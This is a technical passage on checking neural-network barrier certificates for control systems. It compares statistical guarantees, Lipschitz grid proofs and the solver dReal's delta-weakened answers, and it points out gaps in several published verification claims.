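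Afterwards they plotted violations on two-dimensional slices of the state space, setting the remaining state variables to zero. For a quadrotor with nine state variables, the largest violation on a grid with a spacing of 0.008 was 0.00019. For a planar quadrotor among obstacles, the largest violation was 0.073. They concluded from the first plot that the function is "valid throughout most of the domain", but a two-dimensional slice has no volume in nine dimensions, so it cannot support that conclusion. They were more careful about a car model with seven state variables. Its slice showed no violation, but they thought other slices probably would, because the simulated car still had some tracking error.

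In simulations with varying physical parameters, the safety rate was 100% on four tasks. On the planar quadrotor task, 83% of trials reached the goal without a collision, compared with 53% for the better of two versions of a standard control method. Every run for the nine-variable quadrotor began at the same state and only the mass varied, so its 100% safety rate applies to a single starting state.

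Dawson and colleagues argue that small, scattered violations cause at most temporary overshoots, citing a theory of "almost Lyapunov functions". They may be right, but even a temporary overshoot at the edge of the safe set is a safety failure. They accept that the certified set might have to shrink but don't calculate by how much. In their supplement, they write only that the theory "may generalize" to functions like theirs. Finally, they say they "do not claim to have exhaustively verified" the functions, and add that "good empirical performance is not a substitute for guarantees based on rigorous verification".

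### Guarantees from the training samples

The 3/N bound does not apply to training samples because training chose the network to fit them. A generalisation bound allows for this by adding a term for the flexibility of the network. Qin and colleagues prove one for whole trajectories. Suppose that for each of M agents, z independent training trajectories satisfy all the conditions with a margin γ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chance that a new trajectory contains a violation is, for every agent, at most

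μ (log³ z / γ²) R² + μ log(M log(4b/γ)/δ) / z.

Here b is an upper limit on the size of the quantities in the conditions, and μ is a constant. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions available to training can match random plus and minus signs. More flexible networks have a larger R and so a weaker bound.

Qin and colleagues report no values for R or μ, so the formula cannot give a percentage for their drones. It also requires training and test trajectories to come from the same distribution, but changing the controller changes the trajectories. The researchers generate new trajectories after each update until training settles and argue that the remaining difference is negligible, but leave a systematic analysis to later work. The bound does not cover their tests with 1,024 agents after training with eight. Even with eight agents, the network's control inputs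 violated the derivative condition at about a tenth of the steps. If runs are equally long, at least that fraction of trajectories contain a violation, so no correct bound on the fraction could be lower.

The scenario approach gives an explicit number if training is a convex optimisation problem. It replaces a constraint on every state by the same constraint at N random states. If the problem has d free variables, then with confidence 1 − β a new random state violates the constraint with probability at most ε, where ε satisfies

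Σ (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed over i from 0 to d − 1.

With d = 1, the left side is (1 − ε)ᴺ, which gives the 3/N bound again. With 1,000 free weights and a million samples, ε is about 0.00105 at 95% confidence, roughly 350 times the bound from testing a finished network on a million fresh samples. According to the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), the guarantee holds for any sampling distribution but "only ensures constraint satisfaction for most realizations", which can be undesirable in safety-critical applications.

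*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) applies the scenario approach to neural certificates for systems with random noise. Since a network's training problem is not convex, the method has two stages. First, any training procedure can produce an initial controller and certificate. Then a linear program, which is convex, readjusts some of the certificate's weights and a level b, using constraints only at the sampled states.

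If the constraints held everywhere, the system would reach its goal and avoid the unsafe set with probability at least 1 − 1/b. Bounds like this hold because a nonnegative quantity that starts at or below 1 and never rises on average has at most a 1/b chance of reaching b. However, the scenario theorem allows the constraints to fail on a small set of states. *Training with Hard Constraints* states the bound on the condition that the constraints hold on those states too.

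The result applies to a random state, not to a random trajectory. With b = 100, subtracting ε from a 99% chance of success does not account for the states where the constraints may fail, because most trajectories might pass through those states, as in the example with x₁ and y.

### Conformal prediction and whole trajectories

Conformal prediction ranks N fresh samples by a score, such as how badly each one violates the conditions. A new sample from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking, so its chance of being worse than all N is at most 1/(N + 1).

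*Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning* (2025) uses this to check learned barrier functions, along with Lyapunov functions, which prove stability. Each sampled state receives scores for its violations of the conditions, and the candidate passes if a high quantile of the scores is at most zero. The theorem requires

I₁₋ε(N − l + 1, l) ≤ β,

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function and l sets the quantile. For l = 1, the quantile is the worst score and the requirement reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, the 3/N bound once more. For larger l, a candidate can pass although l − 1 samples violate the conditions, in exchange for a larger ε. The check can therefore accept a function that its own samples have already falsified.

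The same calculation works when each sample is a complete simulated run. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) studies three cars that must not collide, a system with nine state variables. A network approximates how far apart the cars can stay over a fixed period, and the states where its output is high enough form the claimed safe set. Lin and Bansal draw starting states from this set, simulate each run under the network's controller and count the collisions, k. They find ε from the scenario formula, with the sum running from 0 to k. They also prove that conformal prediction gives the same result.

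In one test, 731 of 3,684,118 runs failed, which implies with 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the claimed safe set is safe. At a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁶, this bound falls only to about 99.97%. Tolerating failures at about this rate increased the assured volume from 0.56 to 0.81. However, the candidate is not a valid barrier function, because its safe side contains at least 731 states from which cars collide under the network's controller.

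In this result, 99.979% is the share of starting states that are safe, although one caption in the paper calls it a "confidence". The 90% is the confidence in that figure, given the random draw of the sample, and raising it would not make a new run safer. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) similarly distinguishes an inner probability, which concerns a new trajectory, from an outer one, which concerns the draw of the sampled trajectories.

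Testing whole runs checks for accidents more directly than testing single states does. In the example with x₁ and y, every simulation would end in the unsafe set if it ran long enough, but the quickest trajectory takes 100 time units, so shorter simulations would never reach it. The result applies only to the simulated period and the distribution of starting states. Such tests also examine the controller more than the barrier function. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes these methods as treating the two together as a black box, with no worst-case guarantee.

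The term "formal verification" can obscure whether a guarantee allows failures. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) uses it for conformal prediction applied to complete runs under disturbances. The statistical guarantee is rigorous, but it allows some runs to fail, whereas a valid barrier function allows none.

### The case for statistical tests

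The 3/N bound does not depend on the number of state variables. Lin and Bansal put the practical limit of traditional grid-based reachability methods at about five dimensions, and their test handled nine using only simulations. Qin and colleagues' largest drone experiment has 1,024 agents with eight state variables each, or 8,192 in all. For systems of that size, a statistical result is often the only realistic option. *Training with Hard Constraints* presents its method as a principled way to check high-dimensional systems, "albeit allowing a small chance of violation".

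*CPED-NCBFs* (MS, Dsouza and Prakash, 2025) defends conformal prediction on different grounds, arguing that SMT solvers, mixed-integer programming and bound propagation often give loose, conservative bounds. The complaint is fair, since loose bounds can lead a check to reject valid barrier functions, but a sampled test can make the more dangerous error of accepting invalid ones. The paper's experiments use point-mass and unicycle models, which are small enough that a proof may well be feasible.

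Checking random samples is also a quick first test before a computationally demanding proof, since a single violation shows that the barrier conditions fail. The samples can form part of a proof if a Lipschitz constant limits how much the conditions can change between them.

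## Grids with a Lipschitz bound

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its values at any two states differ by at most L times the distance between them. For a proof, we also need to know how far a state can be from the nearest sample.

### The grid argument

Write the condition as q(x) ≤ 0. For the whole-domain condition q is Ḃ + B, for the initial set it is B, and for the unsafe set it is −B. Suppose that

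- q(xᵢ) ≤ −m at every grid point xᵢ, for some margin m > 0,
- every state in the set lies within distance r of a grid point,
- |q(x) − q(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all states x and y in the set.

If L·r ≤ m, the condition holds at every state, because a state x with nearest grid point xᵢ satisfies

q(x) ≤ q(xᵢ) + L|x − xᵢ| ≤ −m + L·r ≤ 0.

A strict inequality needs L·r < m. Unlike the statistical bounds, this result allows no exceptions. Multiplying B by 10 does not make the check easier, because m and L both grow tenfold.

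For the original derivative condition, the grid check only needs to cover a band around the zero level of B. If B(x) = 0 and L_B is a Lipschitz constant of B, the grid point nearest to x has |B| ≤ L_B·r. It is therefore enough to check that Ḃ ≤ −m at all grid points with |B| ≤ L_B·r, where m > L·r and L is a Lipschitz constant of Ḃ.

In the linear example, Ḃ + B = −|x|² − 1 on the box [−2, 2]ⁿ. The margin is 1. The gradient is −2x, whose length is at most 4√n, at the corners of the box, so L = 4√n and r can be at most 1/(4√n). If we divide the box into cubes of side s and use their centres as the grid, the corners of each cube are s√n/2 from its centre. The side can therefore be at most 1/(2n). That makes 8n cubes along each edge of the box and (8n)ⁿ in total:

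| State variables | Cells |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 256 |
| 3 | 13,824 |
| 4 | about 1 million |
| 6 | about 12 billion |

The six-dimensional check takes about three and a half hours at a million evaluations per second, even though this barrier function is one of the easiest to check.

### Estimated constants

The proof needs an upper bound on how fast q changes, but slopes measured from samples give only lower bounds. In the one-dimensional example, the eight cell centres are ±0.25, ±0.75, ±1.25 and ±1.75. The steepest slope between neighbouring centres is 3, between 1.25 and 1.75. The true Lipschitz constant is 4, which the slope reaches at the edge of the box. The steepest gradient at the centres is 3.5, which is still too low.

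The error does no harm there because the candidate is valid, but it can make a check accept an unsafe system. An example is dx/dt = cos(4πx) − x on [−2, 2], with initial set [−0.1, −0.05], unsafe set [0.05, 0.1] and B(x) = x. Then Ḃ + B = cos(4πx), which equals −1 at all eight cell centres. The slope between any two neighbours and the gradient at every centre are zero, so both estimates give L = 0 and the check accepts B with a margin of 1. But the velocity at x = 0 is 1, and a trajectory from −0.1 enters the unsafe set in less than half a time unit. The true constant is 4π, so L·r is π for this grid. This exceeds the margin, so a check with the true constant would not accept B.

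Real networks are unlikely to line up with the grid this neatly. Still, training on the grid points lowers the checked expression at those points but not necessarily between them.

The same example shows what happens if L is a correct constant for the wrong function. B(x) = x has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. If we use that constant for Ḃ + B, L·r is only 1/4 and the check again accepts. A constant for Ḃ has to account for changes in both the gradient and the velocity. One that always works is

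L_∇·M + L_B·L_f,

where L_∇ and L_f are Lipschitz constants of ∇B and f, M is the highest speed in the region, and L_B bounds the length of the gradient.

For a ReLU network, Ḃ may have no Lipschitz constant. The gradient of B(x) = |x| − 1 jumps from −1 to 1 at x = 0, so if dx/dt = 1, Ḃ jumps as well. Between two grid points a distance s apart on either side of the kink, the slope of Ḃ is 2/s. With this slope as L and r = s/2, L·r equals 1 however fine the grid is, so continuous-time versions of the method need smooth networks, with units such as tanh.

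The grid must also cover the whole set. If we replace the 256 cell centres of the two-dimensional example with 500 random points, an average of about 36 cells contain no point. Enough random points will cover the set with high probability, but the result is a proof only if someone checks that they do.

### Provable constants

*Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022), a survey of neural certificates, notes that the Lipschitz constant can be hard to estimate and that provable upper bounds can be very loose. The simplest provable bound for a network is the product of the norms of its weight matrices, where the norm ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W. A layer with weight matrix W stretches distances by at most ‖W‖, and ReLU and tanh units never stretch them, so this product is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network.

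This bound is loose for the two-unit network |x| − 1 = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) − 1. Each of its two layers has norm √2, so the bound is 2, but the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Each further hidden layer that applies the absolute value again leaves the function unchanged but doubles the bound, which reaches 32 with five hidden layers. A bound that is twice too large multiplies the number of grid cells by 2ⁿ.

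Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, note that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. They recommend a tighter bound from semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation over matrices. This bound uses the fact that when the input of a ReLU or tanh unit changes, the output changes in the same direction and by no more. In the two-unit network, if x increases by d, the first unit's output rises by at most d and the second's falls by at most d. The sum therefore cannot change by more than d, and the semidefinite program gives the exact constant, 1. The product of norms gives a looser bound because it does not account for the opposite signs.

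These methods bound the Lipschitz constant of B, but the derivative condition also needs a Lipschitz constant L_∇ for the gradient of B. Robey and colleagues knew of only one general method for deep networks, "post-hoc sampling", which gives an estimate, not an upper bound. For smooth networks, we can bound the second derivatives layer by layer. For example, with one hidden layer of tanh units, L_∇ is at most 0.77·‖W‖² times the largest absolute output weight, because the second derivative of tanh is at most 0.77 in absolute value.

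Combining separate bounds adds more slack. In the linear example, L_∇ = 2, M = 2√n, L_B = 4√n and L_f = 1, so the bound for Ḃ is 8√n. Adding 4√n for B makes 12√n, three times the true constant for Ḃ + B, because the sum does not account for Ḃ falling where B rises. In six dimensions, the number of cells grows by a factor of 3⁶ = 729, to about 9 trillion, and the check that took three and a half hours takes more than 100 days.

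Local constants can more than make up for this. The constant 4√n describes the corners of the box, where the margin is far larger than 1. At a grid point a distance a from the origin, the margin is 1 + a², and within a distance r of that point the slope is at most 2(a + r). The check therefore needs

2(a + r)·r ≤ 1 + a²,

which holds for every a as long as r ≤ 1/√3. In six dimensions, nine cells along each edge are enough, or 531,441 in total instead of 12 billion. Bound propagation can provide local constants of this kind for networks. The number of cells still grows exponentially with the dimension, but much more slowly.

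### Where published checks get their constant

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies*, trained a controller together with a barrier function and a second function showing that the system reaches its goal. Their training loss penalises only the average of each condition over the samples, so good values at some samples can cancel out a violation at another. Soundness therefore depends entirely on the check after training. They state the grid argument correctly, requiring the checked expression to be below −L·τ at every grid point, where τ measures the spacing. However, they set L·τ to 0.0001 in every experiment and report no value for L.

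In the pendulum experiment, the domain is a rectangle of angles and angular velocities with an area of about 63. Five hundred discs can cover it only if their radius is at least 0.2, so L could be at most 0.0005. The checked expression could then vary by no more than 0.006 between opposite corners of the domain, which is hard to believe for a system whose angular acceleration can change at a rate of 12 per radian. The drone experiment has six state variables and also used 500 points, fewer than the 729 in a grid with three points per coordinate.

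Jin and colleagues also found that values from 0.1 to 0.00001 in place of 0.0001 "do not affect the finally learned control and certificate functions". In a real Lipschitz check, the network, the system and the grid determine this number, so nobody can choose it. Their method is sound as described, but the experiments do not show that they carried it out. The paper's claim of provable safety is therefore unsupported, although the simulated trajectories under the final controllers avoided the unsafe sets.

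Robey and colleagues came closer to a proof. They learn a control barrier function from an expert's safe trajectories, where each sample is a state xᵢ and an input uᵢ. The check applies uᵢ to every state in the ball of radius ε around xᵢ. If the Lipschitz condition holds, every state in the ball has an allowed input that keeps B from crossing zero. They certify the function on the union of these balls, so the samples cover the certified region by definition. A second grid covers a layer around that region, where B must be positive.

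Their theorem requires a local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope anywhere in the ball around a sample. In their two-dimensional test, though, they used the length of the gradient at the sample, the same estimate that gave 3.5 instead of 4 in the one-dimensional example. The error is probably small because the balls are small, with ε = 0.01666. If H bounds the second derivatives of the checked expression, the estimate understates how much the expression can change within a ball by at most H·ε²/2, or about 0.00014·H. If a sample passes by only 0.001, a violation near it could go undetected once H reaches about 7.

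A bound on H would turn this check into a proof. It should be possible to derive one, since the function in this test is a sum of 200 cosines, and every derivative of a cosine is bounded. Without it, the claim that they "explicitly compute and verify all of the conditions" is slightly too strong. Their other test involves two aircraft with six state variables in total. For this test they trained a tanh network with two hidden layers of 64 units, but they report only simulations for it, with no Lipschitz check.

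Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, extended the approach to controllers that receive measurements, such as camera images, instead of the exact state. Their conditions involve constants for the learned function, the system's dynamics and the map from states to measurements. They assume models of the dynamics and the measurement map with known error bounds, so the guarantee depends on the quality of those models.

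### A constant for B used for its derivative

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Synthesis of Barrier Certificates Using Fourier Kolmogorov-Arnold Network*, use a network that learns a sum of sines and cosines for each connection. Their theorem accepts a barrier function if

L·ε + η ≤ 0,

where ε is the grid density, η is a negative number that plays the role of −m, and L is "the Lipschitz constant of B". They prove this for the initial-set condition, and it works equally well for the unsafe-set condition. For the derivative condition, they write only that "a similar reasoning" applies. It does not, because the checked expression there is Ḃ, and a constant for B does not limit how fast Ḃ changes.

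One of their own examples shows what the constant leaves out. It is a model of an aircraft with position (x, y) and heading φ, in which the rate of change of φ includes the term

(3x sin φ + 3y cos φ) / (0.5 + x² + y²).

Near the origin, with φ = 0, this term changes by 6 for each unit of y. That slope affects Ḃ but not the Lipschitz constant of B.

A second gap arises because the training loss applies the derivative condition only to samples with B(x) = 0. If η covers the same samples, the theorem accepts B(x) = x for the unsafe system dx/dt = 1 from earlier, with initial set [−1, −1/2] and unsafe set [1/2, 1]. On the grid of eight cells, no cell centre has B = 0, so the derivative condition is never checked. B is −0.75 at the only centre in the initial set and 0.75 at the only one in the unsafe set, so η = −0.75. With L = 1 and ε = 1/4, L·ε + η is −0.5. Checking the derivative condition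 in a band of width L_B·r on either side of zero would close this gap.

The paper does not explain how the program computes L. A provable value would be easy to obtain for this type of network, because the slope of a·cos x + b·sin x is never more than √(a² + b²). The training was also not designed to produce a margin, because the offsets that could create one were all set to zero in the experiments.

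These gaps may not have affected any of the seven published barrier functions. The program tries the solver dReal first and uses the Lipschitz check only after a maximum number of failed rounds (the paper's example is 10). All seven systems finished within four rounds. If the limit was 10, dReal must have accepted all seven functions, so their validity depends on what dReal's answers guarantee.

### Constants controlled during training

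*Safe Control with Learned Certificates* also criticises Lipschitz checks because they come after training and do little to guide it. Anand and Zamani (2023), in *Formally Verified Neural Network Control Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems*, build the check into training. They train a control barrier function and a controller together for a discrete-time system, using finitely many samples of its behaviour. A "validity condition" based on the Lipschitz continuity of the networks is meant to extend the result from the samples to every state by the time training ends.

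This works for the networks because their weights are known, but the system is unknown. Samples alone cannot bound how fast the system's behaviour changes between them, as the cosine example shows. Any such guarantee therefore needs an assumption about the system, typically a supplied Lipschitz constant. If that constant is an estimate, the guarantee is conditional on it, however carefully the training controls the networks.

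*Learning a formally verified control barrier function in stochastic environment* (2024) applies the idea to continuous-time systems with random noise. Noise adds a term with second derivatives of B to the average rate of change of B, so the training enforces Lipschitz bounds on the network and its first and second derivatives. These are the right quantities to control, and they include the gradient bound missing from the theorem of Zhang, Xu and colleagues. The proof also needs bounds on the system's dynamics and noise.

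### Neural supermartingales

The grid argument is easier to apply in discrete time because the condition compares the function's values at successive states and does not involve its gradient. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) uses the argument to prove stability under random disturbances. The method trains a network V whose expected value must fall by at least a fixed amount at each step until the system reaches a target region. If V meets this condition, the system reaches the region with probability 1. It then stays there because, by assumption, no step leads out of the region.

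Let f give the next state from the current state, the controller's input and the disturbance, and let L_V, L_f and L_π be Lipschitz constants of V, f and the controller. Suppose that a state is within τ of a grid point. The controller's inputs at the two differ by at most L_π·τ, so for the same disturbance the next states differ by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ. The values of V at the next states then differ by at most L_V·L_f(1 + L_π)τ, and the current values differ by at most L_V·τ. Together, the change in V over one step can differ by at most K·τ, where

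K = L_V·(L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1).

If the expected value of V falls by more than K·τ at every grid point, it falls at every state outside the target region. Because the grid is finite, the decrease at grid points exceeds K·τ by some minimum amount, which gives the fixed decrease that the theorem needs.

This constant covers every part of the checked expression. Lechner and colleagues compute L_V and L_π from the networks' weights and take L_f as given. They can use ReLU units because V need not be differentiable. To bound the expected value, they split the possible disturbances into cells and bound V over each cell with interval arithmetic, since averaging random draws would give only a statistical bound. Apart from rounding errors, the grid argument is sound if L_f is a true bound.

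The printed formula for one part of the training loss has its sign reversed, so it penalises small Lipschitz constants instead of large ones. This is probably a misprint, but even a real mistake could not make the check accept an invalid function, because the proof does not depend on how training found V.

Lechner and colleagues tested only systems with two state variables. For an inverted pendulum, the program needed a grid spacing of 0.01 and took 176 seconds, including training. For the other system, it needed a spacing of 0.002 and took 559 seconds. Covering the second system's region takes at least 52,500 grid points, and the same spacing in six dimensions would take more than 200 trillion. They suggest using a finer grid only where one is needed.

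## What dReal's two answers mean

The solver dReal starts with the whole domain and divides it only where a coarse calculation cannot rule out a violation. The error margin it allows in solutions affects only one of its two answers.

### Why not solve the formula exactly

For formulas built from polynomials, Tarski found an algorithm that always decides whether a solution exists, though the running time of such methods can grow doubly exponentially. Once formulas can also contain sines, no algorithm can do this. The conditions sin p = 0 and 3 ≤ p ≤ 4 hold only for p = π, and sin(pn) = 0 then holds exactly when n is an integer. A formula with sines can therefore express that a polynomial equation has an integer solution, and no algorithm can decide that for every polynomial equation.

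This argument needs n to be arbitrarily large, but a barrier check confines the state to a bounded region. In *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) left open whether bounded formulas with sines are also undecidable, although they thought it plausible. They proved that bounded formulas are undecidable when they may contain any computable function. Their proof uses numbers that are exactly zero only if some program runs forever. Another program can compute these numbers to any precision, but no amount of precision can confirm that one of them is zero.

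### The weakened formula

The alternative is to stop asking for exact zeros. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, first put the formula into a standard form:

there is an x in the box I such that, for every i, fᵢⱼ(x) = 0 for at least one j.

Inequalities can be written in this form by adding a variable. For example, g(x) ≥ 0 becomes g(x) − v = 0, where v can take any value from zero up to some bound on g. The δ-weakening replaces every fᵢⱼ(x) = 0 with |fᵢⱼ(x)| ≤ δ, where δ is a positive number the user chooses, and leaves the box I unchanged. An inequality g(x) ≥ 0 therefore becomes g(x) ≥ −δ.

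A solver is δ-complete if it always stops and gives one of two answers, correctly:

- "unsat": the original formula has no solution.
- "δ-sat": the δ-weakening has a solution.

Any solution of the original formula also solves the weakened one, so at least one answer is always correct. If only the weakened formula has a solution, both answers are correct and the solver may give either. An "unsat" obtained with δ = 0.1 proves the same thing as one obtained with δ = 10⁻⁹, and a smaller δ only makes false alarms rarer.

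A version of the grid argument proves that such a solver can exist. The solver uses a grid so fine that no fᵢⱼ changes by more than δ/4 between a state and its nearest grid point, and it computes every fᵢⱼ at the grid points with an error below δ/8. If the computed values at some grid point satisfy the formula with |fᵢⱼ| < δ/2 in place of fᵢⱼ = 0, the corresponding true values of |fᵢⱼ| are below 5δ/8, so the weakened formula has a solution. If no grid point passes this test, then at each one there is some i for which every true |fᵢⱼ| is above 3δ/8. Those values stay above δ/8 at every nearby state, so the original formula has no solution.

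This argument needs bounded variables, since otherwise the grid would be infinite. It also needs continuous functions. The Lie derivative of a ReLU network jumps at the kinks, so the theorem doesn't cover a formula that computes it with a step function. Writing out the active and inactive cases of each unit avoids the problem, because each case contains only continuous functions.

With exponentials and sines, the relaxed problem is NP-complete, like deciding whether a Boolean formula can be satisfied. Gao and colleagues contrast this with the exact problem, which is undecidable. NP-complete problems can still take exponential time in the worst case, so the theorem does not guarantee that checking a large network will finish in a reasonable time.

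### How the solver searches

In practice dReal does not evaluate a grid. It uses interval constraint propagation, which relies on interval arithmetic to enclose the values of a function over a whole box. If y lies between 2 and 4, for example, y² lies between 4 and 16. The algorithm keeps a list of boxes, initially just the whole domain, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a box from the list and shrink it by cutting off parts where some constraint cannot hold.
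2. If nothing remains, discard the box.
3. If the remaining box is still wider than a set limit, split it in two and return both halves to the list.
4. Otherwise, stop and answer "δ-sat".

If the list runs out, the answer is "unsat". Gao and colleagues illustrate shrinking with the constraint x − y² = 0, where x is between 1 and 2 and y is between 0 and 4. For y between 2 and 4, x − y² lies between −15 and −2, so it cannot be zero, and one step cuts the range of y to [0, 2].

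The derivative condition of the one-dimensional linear example shows splitting and discarding. With dx/dt = −x and B = x² − 1 on [−2, 2], the solver looks for an x such that

x² − 1 = 0 and −2x² ≥ 0.

Suppose the solver only splits and discards intervals. Both constraints might hold on [0, 2], so it splits that interval into [0, 1] and [1, 2]. On [1, 2], the Lie derivative −2x² is at most −2, which rules out a violation. Both constraints might still hold on [0, 1], so it splits again. On [0, 1/2], B is at most −3/4, so it cannot be zero, and on [1/2, 1] the Lie derivative is at most −1/2. The negative half works the same way, so the solver discards six intervals and answers "unsat". If it also shrinks intervals, it needs no splits, because −2x² ≥ 0 leaves only x = 0, where B = −1.

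For "unsat" to be a proof, the algorithm must never discard a solution. For "δ-sat" to be correct, a box may survive shrinking only if the enclosure of each fᵢⱼ over it contains zero, and the width limit must be small enough that no fᵢⱼ varies by δ or more within a final box. Both answers also depend on correct arithmetic inside the solver. *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2014) shows how to turn "unsat" answers into proofs that a separate program can check, although some of the paper's proofs could not be checked.

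### Three barrier checks

In a barrier check, the solver receives the violation formula, so "unsat" proves that the conditions hold everywhere. "δ-sat" may be a false alarm. For the derivative condition, it means only that some state in X satisfies

|B(x)| ≤ δ and Ḃ(x) ≥ −δ.

In the linear example, these inequalities become x² ≥ 1 − δ and x² ≤ δ/2 for δ up to 1. Both can hold only if 1 − δ ≤ δ/2, or δ ≥ 2/3, so dReal must return "unsat" for any smaller δ. With δ = 0.7, it could return x = 0.57, where B is about −0.68 and Ḃ about −0.65. This state is not on the zero level, and B is decreasing there.

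A false alarm on the other two conditions requires a larger δ, above 3/4 for the initial-set condition and at least 5/4 for the unsafe-set condition. These thresholds assume that the sets enter the formula as bounds on x, which the weakening does not change. If the initial set is instead written as the constraint x² ≤ 1/4, the weakening enlarges it to x² ≤ 1/4 + δ. A false alarm is then possible once δ exceeds 3/8, so two correct encodings of the same check can permit different answers.

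In general, a false alarm on the derivative condition is possible only if δ is at least

m = the smallest value, over all x in X, of the larger of |B(x)| and −Ḃ(x).

If X is closed and bounded, B and Ḃ are continuous, and Ḃ < 0 wherever B = 0, then m is positive. A user who keeps reducing δ will therefore eventually get "unsat", given enough computing time.

The rotation from earlier has dx₁/dt = −x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁, again with B = |x|² − 1, the initial set |x| ≤ 1/2 and the unsafe set |x| ≥ 3/2. B is constant along the circular trajectories, so its Lie derivative Ḃ is exactly zero. The weak inequality Ḃ ≤ 0 therefore holds, and the gradient of B is nonzero on the zero level, so B proves safety. The violation formula for the weak inequality, B = 0 and Ḃ > 0, has no solution. But every state on the unit circle satisfies the weakened formula for every positive δ, so dReal may answer "δ-sat"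 however small δ is.

dReal's answer depends on how it handles the expression −2x₁x₂ + 2x₂x₁. If a program cancels the two terms first, the constraint becomes 0 > 0 and the solver can answer "unsat" at once. Plain interval arithmetic treats the two products as independent. For x₁ between 0.7 and 0.8 and x₂ between 0.6 and 0.7, it bounds Ḃ between −0.28 and 0.28. Smaller boxes give narrower ranges, but these still contain positive numbers, so the solver keeps splitting until it answers "δ-sat".

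The third case is dx/dt = 1 with B = x³, the candidate that passes the weak condition on an unsafe system because its rate is zero at the crossing. The solver searches for a state with x³ = 0 and 3x² > 0. There is none, so an exact solver accepts the flawed candidate. The weakened formula, however, has the solution x = 0 for every δ, so dReal may reject the candidate. It may also accept it, because the original formula has no solution and "unsat" is therefore a correct answer. The table shows how the strict inequality changes the answers dReal may give for the derivative condition.

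| Example | Searching for Ḃ > 0 (weak condition) | Searching for Ḃ ≥ 0 (strict condition) |
|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = −x, B = x² − 1, δ below 2/3 | "unsat" | "unsat" |
| Rotation, B = \|x\|² − 1 | either | "δ-sat" |
| dx/dt = 1, B = x³ | either | "δ-sat" |

With the weak condition, dReal's tolerance does not reliably protect against the flaw, because dReal can return either answer for both a safe system and an unsafe one. With the strict condition, x = 0 is an exact solution of the violation formula for x³, so "unsat" would be wrong and dReal must reject the candidate. The strict condition needs no information about the gradient, but it also rejects the rotation's barrier function.

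### Does a false alarm reveal a fragile system?

Gao and colleagues argue that a false alarm is useful, because a system that would become unsafe under some tiny perturbation "can hardly be regarded as safe in practice". The user can set δ to match the errors that the system must tolerate, and "δ-sat" then shows that the system is not robust. Gao (2014) argues similarly in *Descriptive Control Theory* that the version of a problem with error bounds is the one that matters in practice.

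The argument is convincing for bounded model checking, where the formula describes the system's runs over a fixed number of steps. A solution of the weakened formula is then a run that reaches the unsafe set after small changes to the numbers. For an invariant, the counterpart of a barrier function, they conclude only that "δ-sat" means the proposed invariant fails or would fail under a small perturbation. Neither case implies that the system itself is close to being unsafe.

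The rotation supports this argument. With a small outward push, the system becomes dx₁/dt = −x₂ + εx₁ and dx₂/dt = x₁ + εx₂, and the distance from the origin grows like e^(εt). However small ε is, a trajectory that starts at distance 1/2 reaches the unsafe set after about 1.1/ε time units, or about 1,100 when ε = 0.001. An engineer would want to know that the original system is safe only because it has no outward drift.

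In the linear example, by contrast, dReal may answer "δ-sat" even though the system is robust to disturbances. The function B = (x² − 1)/1000 has the same zero level as B = x² − 1 and proves the same thing, but it lowers m from 2/3 to about 0.00067, so dReal may answer "δ-sat" with δ = 0.001. If a disturbance d of size at most D changes the velocity, so that dx/dt = −x + d, then |x| never exceeds the larger of 1/2 and D. The system therefore stays safe under any disturbance smaller than 3/2, which is more than its undisturbed speed at x = 1.

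Here the perturbation applies to B, not to the physics. A disturbance d in the velocity changes Ḃ by ∇B · d, so a tolerance of δ on Ḃ corresponds to a disturbance of at least δ/|∇B|. For the scaled function at x = 1, the gradient is 0.002, so a tolerance of 0.001 corresponds to a disturbance of 0.5. A user would have to convert δ into physical units this way before treating "δ-sat" as a sign of fragility. Even then, the result shows only that a disturbance could push the state across the zero level of B, which may be far from the unsafe set.

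Scaling B up can also remove some false alarms. Multiplying B by 1,000 raises m by the same factor, which has the same effect as dividing δ by 1,000. This does not help with the rotation, where m is zero.

### When "δ-sat" means success

So far, the uncertain answer has led only to unnecessary rejections. It becomes dangerous when the solver also searches for the barrier function's parameters. The solver must then decide whether there are parameters p for which the conditions hold for all states x, which is called an exists–forall problem. This formula describes success instead of a violation, so "unsat" means that no suitable parameters exist, and "δ-sat" means that some parameters satisfy the weakened conditions.

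In the earlier unsafe system, dx/dt = 1, the state starts to the left of zero and must not reach the unsafe set to the right. The solver might search for a barrier function B = p·x, with p between 0.01 and 1, such that Ḃ ≤ 0 everywhere. No such p exists, because Ḃ = p ≥ 0.01. But with δ = 0.05, the requirement weakens to Ḃ ≤ 0.05, which p = 0.03 satisfies. This choice also gives B the right sign on both sets without the tolerance. The solver may therefore answer "δ-sat" and return B = 0.03x for an unsafe system.

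If the parameters can make B small enough, B's rate of change will fall within the tolerance however fast the system moves. The allowed range of the parameters therefore matters as much as δ.

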